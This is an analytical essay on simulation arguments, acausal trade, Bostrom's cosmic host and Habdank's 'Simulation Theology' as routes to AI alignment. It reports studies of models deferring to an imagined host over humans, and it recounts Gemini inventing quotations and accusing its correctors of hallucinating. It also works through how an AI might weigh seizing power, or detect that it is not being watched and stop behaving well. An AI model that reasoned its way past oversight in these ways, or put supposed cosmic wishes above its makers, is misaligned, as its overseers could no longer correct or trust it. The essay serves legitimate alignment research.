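But an AI does not need to rank all of them. Let *b* be the probability that it is in base reality, and *c* the number of planets that it would give up there by sparing humanity. Let *p*₊ be the probability of simulators who give it *r*₊ more planets if it spares humanity, and *p*₋ the probability of simulators who give it *r*₋ more if it doesn't. An AI that wants as many real planets as possible should spare humanity when

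$$p_{+}r_{+}-p_{-}r_{-}>b\,c$$

This condition does not include the probability of simulators who don't care how the AI treats humans. Suppose an AI assigns a probability of 25% to being in base reality, 50% to indifferent simulators, 20% to simulators who reward mercy with ten planets, and 5% to simulators who reward the opposite with ten planets. Sparing humanity gains the AI an average of 2 planets from simulators who reward mercy and forfeits 0.5 from those who reward the opposite. The net gain of 1.5 planets is six times the expected loss of 0.25 from giving up one planet in base reality. If the AI rules out indifferent simulators, the other probabilities all double, so the gain is still six times the loss.

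This matters for the dispute among Matolcsi, Miller and Turchin. A maximiser that only gathers data has no reason to reward or punish the AIs it observes, so it counts as indifferent even if it runs most of the simulations. Simulators with unrelated wishes don't cancel Matolcsi's offer either, because the AI could, for example, build a gold obelisk for a simulator that wants one and still leave people alone.

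The offer fails if the opposing simulators are nearly as likely and would reward the AI as much. With 21% for simulators who reward mercy, 19% for those who reward the opposite and 25% for base reality, the expected net gain from mercy is only 0.2 planets, less than the expected loss of 0.25. An AI that can't tell which side its simulators are on should consider both sides equally likely. The rewards then cancel, and it will do whatever it would have done without the simulators.

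There is some reason to expect the two sides to be unequal. A commenter proposes that simulators might run "Karma Tests", which reward agents for being kind to weaker ones, so that the simulators' own more powerful adversaries wonder whether they are being tested too. Anyone who fears a stronger opponent has this motive, including a misaligned AI. Rewarding cruelty to the weak would only make sense for someone who expects to be the strongest, or who wants something specific that kindness prevents. This asymmetry is plausible, but it may not be enough if it is small, and the argument assumes that the powerful adversaries can't work out that they are in base reality. The commenter suggests that simulators could prevent this by giving the minds they test false beliefs about mathematics and logic. An AI that took this possibility seriously would have little basis for calculating any of the probabilities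 in the formula.

Humans who suspect that they are in a simulation have the same problem, with less evidence. Matolcsi has no clear guess about what simulators would expect of him, beyond ordinary morality, and tentatively concludes that the idea shouldn't change how people behave. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, posted an idea much like Miller and Turchin's before they did, but does not take it very seriously. He thinks a simulation is most useful if its physics matches that of base reality, in which case he should follow roughly the same policy whether or not he is in one.

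### Which values spread through space

The formula for *P*(*i*) also depends on resources, and some writers try to predict which values the civilisations with the most resources will hold. The economist Robin Hanson calls civilisations "grabby" if they expand quickly and keep what they take. In *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, Jim Buhler (2023) argues that, all else equal, values that favour expansion will be over-represented among the most powerful civilisations. A civilisation that loves expansion for its own sake will probably settle more space than one that regards settlement as pollution.

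Buhler distinguishes selection between civilisations from selection within them. Selection between civilisations may have only a small effect because nothing travels faster than light. A civilisation expanding at 90% of the speed of light fills about 75% as much space in the same time as one expanding at 99%, as long as neither gets in the other's way. This difference is small compared with the hundredfold differences in spending on simulations in the table. A commenter on Buhler's post adds that with good enough propulsion, even slightly grabby civilisations would travel at nearly the speed of light.

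Hanson argued in 1998 that colonists at the edge of an expanding civilisation will come to value whatever keeps them there, because those with other priorities fall behind. Small advantages can accumulate, so a group that founds 1% more colonies than another in each generation of settlement will have about 21,000 times as many after 1,000 generations. This selection stops if the civilisation fixes its values early, for example by handing control to an AI that never changes its goals. Buhler thinks that, unless this happens, selection within civilisations is much more important than selection between them.

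A good objection to both kinds of selection, which Buhler also discusses, is that agents with very different goals could all expand first and pursue their goals later. Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that agents who want to fill the universe with happy lives would expand almost as effectively as agents who want only to expand. If caring about happiness slowed their probes by one part in a trillion, the probes would be a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years.

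The objection is weaker if expansion requires something that certain values forbid. A commenter gives the example of a civilisation that can reach the most advanced technology only by creating programs that suffer. Civilisations that refuse to do this would fall behind those that don't mind. Refusing would set them back much less if there were other routes to the same technology, but nobody knows whether there are.

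Humanity is our only example, and so far it suggests modest selection for grabbiness. Another commenter thinks the people competing to control advanced AI are more grabby than average, but not drastically. Buhler replies that the relevant race has not begun, because nobody is colonising space yet.

Misaligned AI makes these predictions harder still. Natural selection, cultural evolution and the risk of self-destruction may all shape the values of biological species. But if a species loses control to an AI with different goals, much of that history becomes irrelevant to the AI's goals. One commenter expects misaligned AIs' goals to be spread more evenly over all possible values than those of the species that built them. If Miller and Turchin's hypothesis is right, we could therefore infer little about our simulator from how evolution shapes aliens.

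Success at expansion also doesn't imply an interest in simulations. Suppose each pure expander controls ten times the resources of any other civilisation but devotes a thousandth as large a share of them to simulations like ours. If the two types are equally common, the expanders will run only about 1% of those simulations.

### Whether other civilisations resemble ours

A more optimistic idea is that successful civilisations end up much like our own. According to the 2025 Civ-Similarity hypothesis, a space-faring civilisation descended from humans would produce about as much value per unit of resources, in expectation, as one descended from aliens. If aliens would settle the same space and use it equally well, then for people who want to improve the distant future, preventing human extinction is less important relative to making sure that any AI we send into space has good values.

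Supporters argue partly that, because we have no idea whether human ancestry makes a civilisation better or worse, we should expect one descended from humans to be average. *Alien Counterfactuals* similarly recommends assuming that our society will have the average values of grabby civilisations until we find good evidence to the contrary. Critics reply that not knowing how two things compare is different from having reason to think them equal. One also points out that people can influence humanity's future but not the future of aliens, so an equal starting estimate doesn't make the two equally worth working on. Another worries that alien civilisations might be intelligent without being conscious.

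We also can't infer much about what a civilisation wants from its having the same expected value as ours. Suppose each civilisation independently ends up with one of a hundred equally likely value systems. Ours and a distant one then have the same expected value by any standard, but only a 1 in 100 chance of sharing a value system. An AI trying to please simulators needs to know which system they have.

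In a second argument, the hypothesis's defenders do try to narrow down the possibilities. They describe a series of competitions with few winners, first between forms of life, kinds of planet and species, and later between regions, states, companies and individuals. They suggest that the winners on Earth might be the ten to ten thousand people with the most influence over AI. Similar competitions elsewhere should produce similar winners, who would be intelligent, wealthy, good at working with others and keen on influence and technology.

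These traits describe how people gain the power to shape the future more than how they will use it. A rich and ambitious engineer might want to spread a religion, abolish animal suffering or outlive everyone else. Natural selection may also favour cooperation among relatives or between neighbours who can return help. Such cooperation could be common among aliens, but it need not extend to strangers in a simulation. *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* suggests that studying alien values might also help us understand how our own successors will change, which could make the work worthwhile even if the predictions are too weak to guide an AI.

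Similar assumptions support more ambitious claims about distant civilisations. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) suggests that the preferences of powerful agents elsewhere may already set norms that our AI should respect. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) replies that this depends on assumptions that need better grounding: that advanced AIs have certain motivations, that aliens are rational and want to expand, and that very different minds come to think alike.

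## Designing an AI to respect the values of other civilisations

Ten years before he proposed the cosmic host, Bostrom (2014) suggested another way of using beliefs about distant civilisations to choose an AI's values. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* proposes building an AI that wants to do what superintelligences elsewhere would want, as a fallback in case nobody works out in time how to give an AI human values. This is nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's advice that an AI should not think about distant superintelligences at all.

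One commenter on *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* found the name "Hail Mary" confusing. In American football, a Hail Mary is a long, desperate pass with little chance of success, but Bostrom is aiming for a high chance of a small win.

### Following the lead of distant AIs

The 2014 paper predates large language models and assumes that programmers will write an AI's goal in code. They could easily write "calculate as many digits of π as possible", but a superintelligence with that goal would probably be dangerous. A much better goal would be to do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. Yudkowsky calls this coherent extrapolated volition, but nobody knew how to write it in code. Bostrom therefore looks for a simpler goal that might still lead to an acceptable outcome. Superintelligences elsewhere should be better than we are at encoding values,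 and some of them may care about beings like us.

In the original version, the AI copies the physical structures that it thinks alien superintelligences build. It can't know exactly what these structures are, so it has to build similar ones, and programmers would have to define similarity. By a crude physical measure, a large human may be more similar to a cylinder of the same size and mass than to a small human.

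Another version avoids this problem by having the AI imagine a message appearing in front of an alien superintelligence. The message describes the AI's situation and contains a request for source code to run. The AI then runs whatever program it thinks the alien would send. The alien might send a program that carries out humanity's wishes, or one that carries out the alien's own. Programmers would still have to define what counts as an agent, and what an agent would do in a situation it may never face.

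### Porous values

The paper's new idea is to have the AI trade with superintelligences elsewhere. Bostrom calls a value porous if it concerns a huge volume of space but takes hardly any resources to satisfy in any one place, which leaves room there for other values. For example, an AI might want every region the size of the observable universe to contain at least one "cookie", such as a particular one-megabyte file. The AI can make cookies only within its own reach, but a superintelligence elsewhere could make one using almost no resources, in return for some influence over what the AI does here.

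This would be acausal trade. Our AI predicts that others will make cookies only if it gives them influence, and they predict that it will do so. If some of them want to help humans, they don't need to know anything about the people on Earth, because they can leave the details to our AI.

Bostrom suggests adding the porous value to whatever main goal the programmers choose. If *U*₁ is how well the AI achieves its main goal, and *U*₂ is the fraction of alien superintelligences that make a cookie, then for positive *U*₁ its total utility is

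$$U=U_1(1+\gamma U_2)+\varepsilon U_2$$

Here γ sets how much cookies matter, and ε is a tiny number that gives them some value to the AI even when *U*₁ is zero.

Suppose the programmers make a mistake and the AI's main goal is to make paperclips. It can reach 100 billion galaxies, and γ is 0.1. If another 1% of alien superintelligences make a cookie, the AI's utility rises by 0.1%, so it would give up as many as 100 million galaxies for this. Suppose the aliens secure only 1% of that gain, only 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and those values carry only 1% of the weight in their decisions. Humans would still get 100 galaxies. Bostrom gives figures ten times as high, with a billion galaxies traded and a thousand for humans, but these don't follow from his formula.

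The example assumes that the other superintelligences are, on balance, indifferent to humans. Even if the friendly share were 10,000 times smaller, humans would get a hundredth of a galaxy, which is about a billion stars. But superintelligences that specifically want humans gone could use their influence to bring that about, and the proposal gives no estimate of how common such superintelligences are.

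Cookies seem a fairly safe thing to want if others might make threats. *U*₂ can't fall below zero, and it would be about zero if nobody traded, so the worst that most superintelligences could do is decline to make a cookie. The more serious problem is that programmers have to specify *U*₂ correctly even if they made a mistake in *U*₁. Bostrom chose a simple value for this reason. But developers now train neural networks instead of writing their goals, and it may be no easier to train an AI to want a certain file than to train it to care about people.

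### Choosing a cookie

A cookie must take few resources for a superintelligence to make, be easy for humans to define and be unlikely to arise by accident. Superintelligences should be able to guess what it is, but civilisations at our level should not, since they couldn't offer the same benefits in return. A superintelligence doesn't need to guess right the first time, because it could easily make a septillion different files.

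Bostrom explains why using the human genome as the cookie would fail to select human-like partners. In a small universe, probably nobody else has our DNA. A universe large enough for someone else to have it would contain so many civilisations that, for almost any plausible genome, some young AI would be looking for it. An alien superintelligence of any origin could then make an arbitrary genome and still find a trading partner.

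How the AI counts cookies also matters. Suppose it wants to maximise the fraction of regions that contain one, but only one region in 10^200 contains a superintelligence. All the superintelligences together could then raise *U*₂ by only 10^−200, so the AI would ignore them. If it instead counts the fraction of superintelligences that make a cookie, they have a reason to copy themselves to gain influence. Bostrom would count only superintelligences that arose independently, though this gives them a reason to prevent others from arising.

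There may also be many young AIs that want cookies. If superintelligences are going to make every kind of cookie anyway, our AI has no reason to give them anything in return. Bostrom suggests an exclusivity clause, under which a cookie counts only if someone made it to trade with this AI. And if too many superintelligences want influence, each one's share may be worth no more than the cookie, so he suggests making the AI care only about a certain number of the nearest superintelligences.

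These repairs seem sensible, but each requires programmers to define something new, such as independent origin or what would have happened if the AI had wanted a different file. Each repair they need makes the proposal less useful as a simple fallback.

### Why a host might exist

In 2024, Bostrom went beyond trade and argued that we may owe other civilisations some deference. The "cosmic host", as he calls it, consists of the agents whose preferences and agreements dominate the cosmos at the largest scale. This host might be a single god or a great many civilisations.

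He thinks a host probably exists because it could exist in several ways. If we are in a simulation, there is at least one simulator. If space is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations, even though the part we can observe may contain none. Some theories of cosmic inflation and string theory allow for a vast number of other universes. Many religions describe a god who would belong to the host, and humans may create a future member by building a superintelligence. The self-indication assumption (SIA) would raise the probability further by favouring worlds with many observers.

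The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is a less straightforward reason. Suppose a quantum coin toss decides whether a simulator arises who will run vast numbers of simulations. If only one outcome happens, and we reject SIA, the chance that we are in a simulation is about 50%. If both outcomes happen in different branches, simulated observers greatly outnumber the rest, and the chance is close to 100%. But the expected number of simulated observers, weighted by branch, is the same in both cases. Bostrom suggests that someone who cares impartially about all the branches may therefore have no reason to act differently.

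If a host could exist in several ways, it is more likely that one does, but no more likely that it wants any particular thing. Suppose there is a 20% chance of simulators, a 60% chance of distant civilisations and a 10% chance of a god, all independent. The chance that at least one host exists is then 71%. But simulators might want an informative experiment, distant civilisations a reliable trading partner, and a god obedience or love, so an AI couldn't use the 71% figure to choose between these aims.

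### What it might want, and how we could find out

Even a host that can't reach our part of space might influence it through acausal trade. It might also meet us later, or admit a superintelligence that we build.

Bostrom gives several reasons why members of the host might share norms. Advanced societies with AI advisers and the ability to redesign themselves may come to want similar things. Members could also negotiate, or coordinate by predicting one another's choices. Two members in conflict might want a third party strong enough to make them both stop, as two countries at war might.

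Self-interest is one reason to respect cosmic norms, if our fate depends on the host. Bostrom also gives moral reasons. For example, a strong passenger in a shared sleeping compartment on a train may have a duty to leave the window open if everyone else wants it open, even though he could force it shut. Cosmic norms might even be part of morality itself. If moral truths are instead independent of anyone's wishes, the host is probably better than we are at finding them.

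Bostrom says much less about what the norms are. He expects a "good cosmic citizen" to be cooperative, modest and law-abiding, and to use some of its resources for its own purposes, but the host would decide what share. The host might give every civilisation one vote, or give each civilisation one vote for every joule of energy that civilisation controls. Bostrom thinks we should not insist on the scheme that seems fairest to us.

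A newcomer that has never heard from the host would have to learn its norms indirectly. Bostrom suggests imagining how a disinterested observer would see a dispute, or what moral views a species with a different evolutionary history might reach. People could also keep their options open until they or their AI understand more. Waiting works only if those who eventually understand the norms are willing to follow them. If not, what people decide now may matter more to the host.

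This method seems better at correcting human bias than at discovering alien preferences. A person who tries to judge impartially may become fairer to strangers and animals, but gains no new evidence about anyone outside Earth.

Lincoln Cannon, a religious transhumanist, uses Mormon scripture to fill in the host's preferences in *God the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation* (2024), a sympathetic reply to Bostrom. He identifies the host with God and finds many of Bostrom's suggestions in that scripture, including a creator who gives up control so that others can grow. He also argues that superintelligences of similar power will tend to cooperate, and that their cooperation will eventually look just like compassion. This may be true of how they treat one another, but the argument doesn't cover humans, who have far less power.

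### Whether the host would want us to hurry

Humans have little effect beyond one planet and little idea of what cosmic norms require. A superintelligence could understand those norms better and do more to apply them, so Bostrom suggests that the host may want us to build one. If the superintelligence fully shares the host's aims, the host risks very little, since the AI would shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist.

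Bostrom then considers what the host would think of delaying superintelligence. The passage of time itself probably matters little to the host, though about 60 million people die each year. It would be more concerned that a delay might become permanent. Bostrom compares a six-month pause by a developer with a year's lead, which stops to check its safety mechanisms, with a six-month worldwide government ban on advanced AI. The developer's pause would end when competitors caught up, but the ban might create institutions and attitudes that prolong it. He tentatively concludes that the host would dislike delays that make it much more likely that nobody ever builds a superintelligence.

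He considers it unclear whether delay would make the AI a better cosmic citizen, and the answer could reverse the conclusion. Suppose a delay lowers the chance that anyone ever builds a superintelligence from 95% to 85%, and that the host values only a cooperative one. If a superintelligence built without the delay has a 50% chance of being cooperative, the delay benefits the host if it raises that chance above about 56%. If an uncooperative superintelligence would do the host twice as much harm as a cooperative one would do good, the host would favour the delay even if the chance stayed at 50%.

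Bostrom accepts that the host may want us to solve the alignment problem first, provided the solution also suits the host. Human wishes are comparatively easy to satisfy, since most people would prefer one guaranteed galaxy to a 1% chance of a hundred. An AI that shared this attitude would leave more for others than one that always wanted more.

But the host's interests could also conflict with ours. If failures of alignment usually produce AIs with the same goal, and most members of the host are such AIs, they may prefer our attempt at alignment to fail too. An AI that sided with them would then be helping to defeat its own makers. Bostrom's moral reasons for deference may support following the host's norms, even odd ones, but they don't clearly extend this far.

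### The steps from a host to a norm

*What can we say about the cosmic host* treats Bostrom's argument as a series of assumptions, each of which depends on the earlier ones. Advanced civilisations must be rational in a sense that lets us predict them. They must be able to coordinate over huge distances and have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole. Some of those preferences must give us reasons to act, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each assumption had a 70% chance of being true given the previous ones, the chance that all five are true would be only about 17%.

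The post gives reasons for doubt at every step. Human reasoning may be a poor guide to other minds, because evolution fits each species' abilities to its own surroundings. Octopuses, for example, are intelligent and have dextrous limbs, but their surroundings have never required them to build radio telescopes. An alien species could be very good at getting what it wants and still have no concept of a moral reason.

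Civilisations could coordinate in three ways, which would produce different norms. Those that meet could negotiate, but because messages would take thousands of years, they might be able to enforce only what they can check at their shared border. Stronger civilisations might influence weaker ones without governing them, though this is domination rather than a norm if the stronger side can impose it with almost no effort. Civilisations that never meet could coordinate only by reasoning about one another, which requires them to make decisions in similar ways.

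Many advanced civilisations may have no preferences about our part of space. Some may have merged into their environments or may be hiding from possible attackers. Others may be dormant for billions of years until the universe is cold enough for more efficient computing. If the host includes only a small share of advanced civilisations, it has less moral authority over us, although we may still have reason to fear it.

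A superintelligence trying to discover the norms may not be able to tell by reasoning alone whether a host exists, and might need evidence from a search for alien life. The post suggests a minimal set of norms that many cooperative civilisations might accept: keep one's beliefs accurate, give some weight to everyone's welfare, prevent extreme suffering, cooperate with similar agents, and avoid irreversible harm. It adds that a future could meet all these standards and still contain nothing that makes life enjoyable.

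An AI could act on Bostrom's call for humility by giving cosmic norms a small weight at first, and more as evidence about them accumulates. This seems the best version of his proposal because it limits the effects of a mistake about the host. It also leaves the AI with little to do for the host until there is more evidence.

### When an AI defers to the wrong host

An AI that defers to the host has to act on its own beliefs about what the host wants. If it gives up resources or refuses an order for the sake of civilisations that nobody has observed, its makers can't easily tell whether it has found a real obligation or made a mistake. Either way, it is putting the host's supposed wishes ahead of its makers' wishes.

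*ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (2026), a companion to the assessment of Bostrom's ladder, reports several conversations in which language models discussed such risks. "ECL" stands for evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that similar agents have reason to cooperate even if they never interact. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 objected that Bostrom treats aliens and simulators as one kind of authority. It argued that we might defer to powerful aliens just to survive, but learning that we are in a simulation would make us rethink what our values apply to. Google's Gemini 3 Pro pointed out that an AI trained to expect a peaceful cosmos might announce itself to predators. It also described a "False God Exploit", in which someone takes advantage of an AI's deference to a cosmic authority.

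Gemini itself formed a mistaken picture of a document it was given in a panel discussion. The document put the chance of a cosmic host at about 10%, but in two separate runs Gemini claimed that the text expressed near certainty and made up wording to support this. Claude and GPT models corrected it with exact quotations. In one run, Gemini never accepted the correction and accused them of hallucinating. The behaviour could no longer be reproduced later, but by then Gemini's developer had officially retired the model.

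### Testing whether models will defer

The same project tested whether instructions can make models put the host first. Language models playing six delegates with different ethical views amended a 37-clause constitution for an AI. Another model combined their amendments into two versions, one giving the host a 10% chance of existing and the other a 90% chance. The models under test then read 30 stories based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths, and chose between helping humans, reducing suffering and following the host.

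Without a constitution, Gemini 3 Pro put the host first in 18% of its answers. This rose to 35% with the 90% version and fell to about 3% with the 10% version. Claude Opus 4.6 put the host first in 7% of its answers without a constitution, and the 90% version raised this by 3 percentage points. Most tests used three runs of the 30 stories, so 3 points is about three answers out of 90. GPT-5.1 put the host first less often after reading the 90% version.

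Another constitution did not mention aliens or simulations and only told models to choose policies that would work well if similar agents everywhere adopted them. It raised Gemini's figure by 25 points, more than the version about the host did. Gemini may have been responding to the reasoning behind cosmic cooperation and not just to talk of aliens. But the new constitution also left out a rule that gave absolute priority to preventing severe suffering, and that omission could explain the difference.

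That rule clearly mattered in a story about a machine that kept trillions of simulated beings in torment for the sake of cosmic coordination. Several models favoured keeping the machine running, but chose to prevent the suffering after they read the 90% constitution. One of them, a version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering, argued that accepting torture would destroy the trust that cosmic cooperation needs.

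In each of these stories, a language model had already decided which answer the host would prefer, so the results are evidence about whether models will defer to a host whose wishes they know, not whether they could discover those wishes. One proposed follow-up would give models a document of similar length and structure but with subtly scrambled reasoning. If Gemini deferred to the host just as often after reading it, Gemini was probably not following the argument. Another would look for a pattern of activity inside the models linked to reasoning about similar agents, and test whether strengthening it makes them defer more often.

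## Teaching an AI that it may always be observed

The constitutions in the cosmic host experiments affected a model only while they were in its context. A more ambitious idea is to train an AI to always believe that simulators are watching it. Stephen Casper described the benefit in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*. If an AI thinks simulators will shut it down for behaving badly, the belief works like an off switch that the AI can't stop anyone from pressing. For example, an AI with the goal of making humans happy might stimulate their brains by force, but if it expects its simulators to object, it has a reason to find a way that involves no coercion or deceit.

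Casper thinks an early general AI might come to this belief by itself. If it expects developers to simulate many such AIs before releasing one, it should conclude that it is probably simulated. Its makers could encourage this belief, for instance by telling it that they had simulated its precursors before building them.

In *A testable framework for AI alignment*, Habdank (2026) goes much further and designs a complete worldview for AI systems, which he calls Simulation Theology.

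### A purpose, a stake and an observer

Engineers often train robots in simulation. They run many virtual robots at once, use each one's experience to improve a shared neural network, and eventually install that network in a physical robot. In Simulation Theology, humans are in the position of the virtual robots, and an optimiser in base reality runs our universe to train a network on human lives. The optimiser plans to use that network for work in its own world.

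This gives an AI three reasons to behave well. First, the world exists for humanity, which gives the AI a purpose. Second, the AI has a stake in humanity's survival, because if humans died out or stopped producing useful data, the optimiser would have no reason to continue the simulation, and the AI would end with it. Third, the optimiser monitors everything, and the AI can't deceive it.

Habdank also wants to rule out less obvious harms, such as an AI keeping humans alive but confining them to identical lives or endless entertainment. In his worldview, this would ruin the data, which have to come from varied lives and free choices. The AI can't take humanity's place either, because the optimiser's network can learn only from humans. And since the AI doesn't know how much harm the optimiser will tolerate, it should do none.

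He adds an "authority limit", under which nobody can claim to speak for the optimiser. A faked message from the optimiser can't authorise anything the AI would not have done anyway. The AI also may not appoint itself the optimiser's enforcer and decide which people are useful to the simulation.

In an earlier version of the paper, Habdank suggested that the optimiser might also give extra computing power to an AI that helped humanity, and called the resulting alignment "unbreakable". In the latest version, from October 2026, he promises the AI only that the simulation will continue, because the hope of a reward could lead it to seek power or resist being switched off. He now presents every claim about the worldview's effects as a hypothesis. He had also suggested in the earlier version that an AI could find evidence of the optimiser in humanity's lucky escapes from extinction. This evidence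 is weak because of a selection effect, as only a species that has survived can look back on its escapes.

### The argument from stakes

Habdank gives a condition for the threat to deter an AI from a harmful act:

$$pqL>G$$

Here *p* can be read as the AI's credence in the worldview, *q* as the probability that the optimiser would end the simulation in response to the act, *L* as what the AI would then lose, and *G* as what it expects to gain from it. If *p* and *q* are both 10%, the threat deters the AI when *L* is more than 100 times *G*.

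An AI doesn't have to be certain that it is being watched to hold back, but even if it is almost sure that it is simulated, it may act as if it were real, because far more is at stake if it is. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 1% chance that it is real. If it seizes power, it gets a million units of what it wants if it is real, and nothing if it is simulated, because the simulators stop it. If it holds back, it gets one unit in either case. Seizing power is then worth 10,000 units on average, compared with one for holding back. The AI would hold back only if it thought the chance of being real was below one in a million.

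The result can reverse if the AI has what Casper calls a "satiable" goal, one that it can almost fully achieve, like filling the cauldron. An AI that values every extra paperclip equally has an insatiable goal. Suppose instead that it values *n* paperclips at *n*/(*n*+1), which rises with *n* but never reaches 1. One paperclip is then worth 0.5 and a million are worth almost 1. With the same 1% chance of being real, seizing power is worth about 0.01 and holding back is worth 0.5, about 50 times as much.

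The argument from stakes is a serious problem for Simulation Theology, which relies on the AI's wish to survive. In the earlier version, Habdank expected AIs to develop this wish because survival helps them achieve almost any goal. But an AI that wants to survive only to make paperclips in base reality loses very little when someone ends a simulation. In the example with the insatiable goal, *pqL* is about 0.99 even if the AI is sure that the optimiser would respond, while *G* is about 10,000. The threat would work much better on an AI that values its own existence wherever it is, or one with a satiable goal.

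Habdank argues that an AI following the worldview loses little if the worldview is false, because following it requires only what ordinary ethics already does. That is true of an AI that already cares about ordinary ethics, but an AI with an insatiable goal would give up nearly everything it could have had.

### A belief that experience can weaken

Even if the belief does restrain an AI, it may not last. Casper expects it to drift if the AI never sees any sign of the simulators intervening. The AI can gather this evidence without misbehaving, by observing how often people and other AIs do terrible things without consequences.

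Suppose an AI starts with 90% credence that an optimiser visibly intervenes in one disaster in ten. After 22 disasters without any intervention, its credence falls to about 47%. If it expects the optimiser to intervene in only one disaster in a thousand, its credence hardly changes, but *q* is tiny and the threat deters it from very little. So the more effective the threat is at first, the faster experience weakens it. An optimiser that tolerates any number of ordinary disasters but ends the simulation if humanity dies out would avoid this problem, but it would deter the AI only from the worst harms.

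A 2024 post, *Alignment by default*, proposes that an AI would have a reason to keep believing that it may be observed. The post responds to an argument by Yudkowsky about a superintelligence that builds a shell around the Sun to capture its energy. Leaving a hole so that sunlight still reached Earth would reduce the energy it captured by about one part in 2.2 billion, but Yudkowsky argues that people shouldn't expect an AI to spare them just because it would lose so little. The post asks whether the AI would think there was much more than a one in 2.2 billion chance that it was in a simulation testing whether it spares its creators.

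The author argues that such an AI would refuse to lower this probability, whatever it observed. Real creators could not trust an AI that behaved well only until it found evidence that it was in the real world, because it would find that evidence soon after its release. A test would be designed to detect this weakness, so an AI that wants to pass should commit to this refusal before examining the evidence. When a commenter asked why anyone able to fool a superintelligence would need such a test, the author replied that the simulation might not have to be very convincing, because the AI would probably commit before looking.

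The commitment makes sense only if the AI already gives enough weight to the possibility of being tested in this way. Commenters pointed out that, at such low probabilities, other small risks matter too. Humans might fight back or build a rival AI, or a delay in building the shell might expose the AI to some natural disaster. One commenter estimated about a 3% chance that an AI would see at least a 1 in 100,000 risk of something really bad happening to it if it killed everyone, with most of that 3% coming from considerations other than being tested.

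### What the observer wants

Simulation Theology tells the AI what its observer wants, whereas *Alignment by default* relies on the AI working this out unaided. One commenter on the post objected that simulators might have almost any purpose, and that those with opposed or unrelated goals could together outweigh those who reward mercy. The post's author replied that nobody can tell which group outweighs the other, so we should be almost completely unsure what the AI would do, which is a much weaker claim than the one in the post's title.

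The author then tried a revised argument but suspected it might prove too much. Someone might plausibly run a simulation to test whether the AI spares humans, but hardly anyone would run one specifically to reward killing them. In most other simulations, human deaths would be a side effect that the AI could avoid by giving up almost nothing.

The commenter answered that people can invent a plausible story for any kind of simulation. The AI might be part of a larger AI's search for the best way to get rid of humanity, or a company might be testing video game characters so it can release the best performer. An AI that suspects it is in a simulation knows nothing about the world outside, so it has no reason to think its simulators want humans to live.

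The post's author compared this to saying that someone who knows God created them has learned nothing about the purpose of life. The commenter answered that an AI considering the simulation hypothesis doesn't know who its creator is. Before considering the hypothesis, it could be fairly sure that its makers were humans who wanted to live. Afterwards, it can't rule out that the humans around it are just part of someone else's experiment.

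Whether the revised argument works may depend on how the simulators score the AI. If they score it in proportion to the energy it collects, sparing Earth lowers its score by less than a billionth. Even a small chance that they are testing for mercy could then be enough to make sparing Earth worthwhile. If they keep only the AI with the highest score, as in the video-game example, the same small loss could mean the AI isn't kept.

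Habdank avoids this uncertainty by specifying an optimiser that values human lives. But his comparison with robots suggests at least as naturally that the simulation is training the AI and that the humans are part of the environment. Engineers already train AIs in simulated environments, so an AI that thinks it is in one might draw this conclusion. Simulation Theology excludes it by stating that the optimiser's network cannot learn from AIs. The earlier version explains that this rule is there to stop an AI from trying to replace humans, which makes the rule desirable but is not evidence that it is true.

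### Whether such a worldview can be taught truthfully

Habdank recognises that a worldview built to control an AI might be a "noble lie", a falsehood that people tell for a good purpose. He sets four conditions for teaching it honestly:

1. It must contradict no observed or measured fact.
2. The AI must learn that its makers constructed it, that its central premise is an open question, and that the AI should believe it only as strongly as the evidence supports.
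3. The AI must describe it truthfully to users who ask.
4. Its makers must publish it, along with evidence of its effects.

He argues that a worldview taught this way is more accountable than the values an AI picks up in ordinary training, because people can read and criticise it. This seems right, and an AI that knows where its worldview came from has not been told a lie. However, the first condition, that the worldview not contradict any known fact, is very easy to meet. A worldview in which the optimiser is training AIs and has no interest in humans also meets it.

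Under the second condition, the AI may not believe the worldview strongly enough for the threat to work. Suppose it thinks it has a 20% chance of being in a simulation, and that one simulator in a thousand resembles the optimiser in Simulation Theology. Its credence in the worldview is then 1 in 5,000. If such an optimiser had a 10% chance of responding to a harmful act, the threat would deter the AI only if the loss were more than 50,000 times the gain from the act. The AI might also give a similar credence to simulators who want the opposite. Habdank replies that deterrence does not require certainty, and proposes to measure whether a lower credence weakens the effect.

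### Nine versions of one model

Habdank has not run any experiments and reports that nobody has trained the worldview into a model. He proposes comparing nine versions of the same model. One gets no further training, and the other eight get the same amount and kind of training with different content. One of those eight learns the full worldview. The table shows what it would mean if another version behaved as well as the one that learned the full worldview.

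| What the other version learns | What an equally good result would suggest |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | The worldview has no effect |
| Ordinary safety lessons | Any extra safety training would work |
| An observer sees everything, but does nothing about it | Belief in being watched is enough |
| Misbehaviour may lead to shutdown or punishment, but no one sees everything | Deterrence is enough |
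| The AI's survival depends on human welfare, with no mention of a simulation | A shared interest is enough |
| Human flourishing matters | A purpose is enough |
| An equally elaborate cosmology that has nothing to do with good behaviour | The story or the model's guess about what researchers want explains the effect |
| The worldview's rules, without the worldview | The reasons add nothing to the rules |

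The experiment would mainly measure how often each version acts covertly, whether it accepts being shut down, and how much its behaviour changes when it seems to be watched. Habdank expects the full worldview to do best, and its advantage to grow in larger models. He would also test each version with arguments against its beliefs and fake messages from the optimiser. He predicts that a model taught only about an observer will do worse on these tests, because it has no other reason to behave once it doubts that the observer exists.

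The comparison with plain rules seems the most useful, because if rules work just as well, developers can avoid teaching an AI a speculative story about the universe. Researchers could first test this without training, by putting each version's lessons in a model's instructions and comparing the results. This would be weaker evidence than training would give, because a model can ignore its instructions or act as if it believes the lessons when it doesn't.

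### How models behave when they suspect a test

For now, the closest evidence comes from models that suspect their developers or other researchers are testing them. Habdank bases his case partly on this evidence, reasoning that if a model behaves better when it believes someone is observing it, making that belief permanent might make the improvement last.

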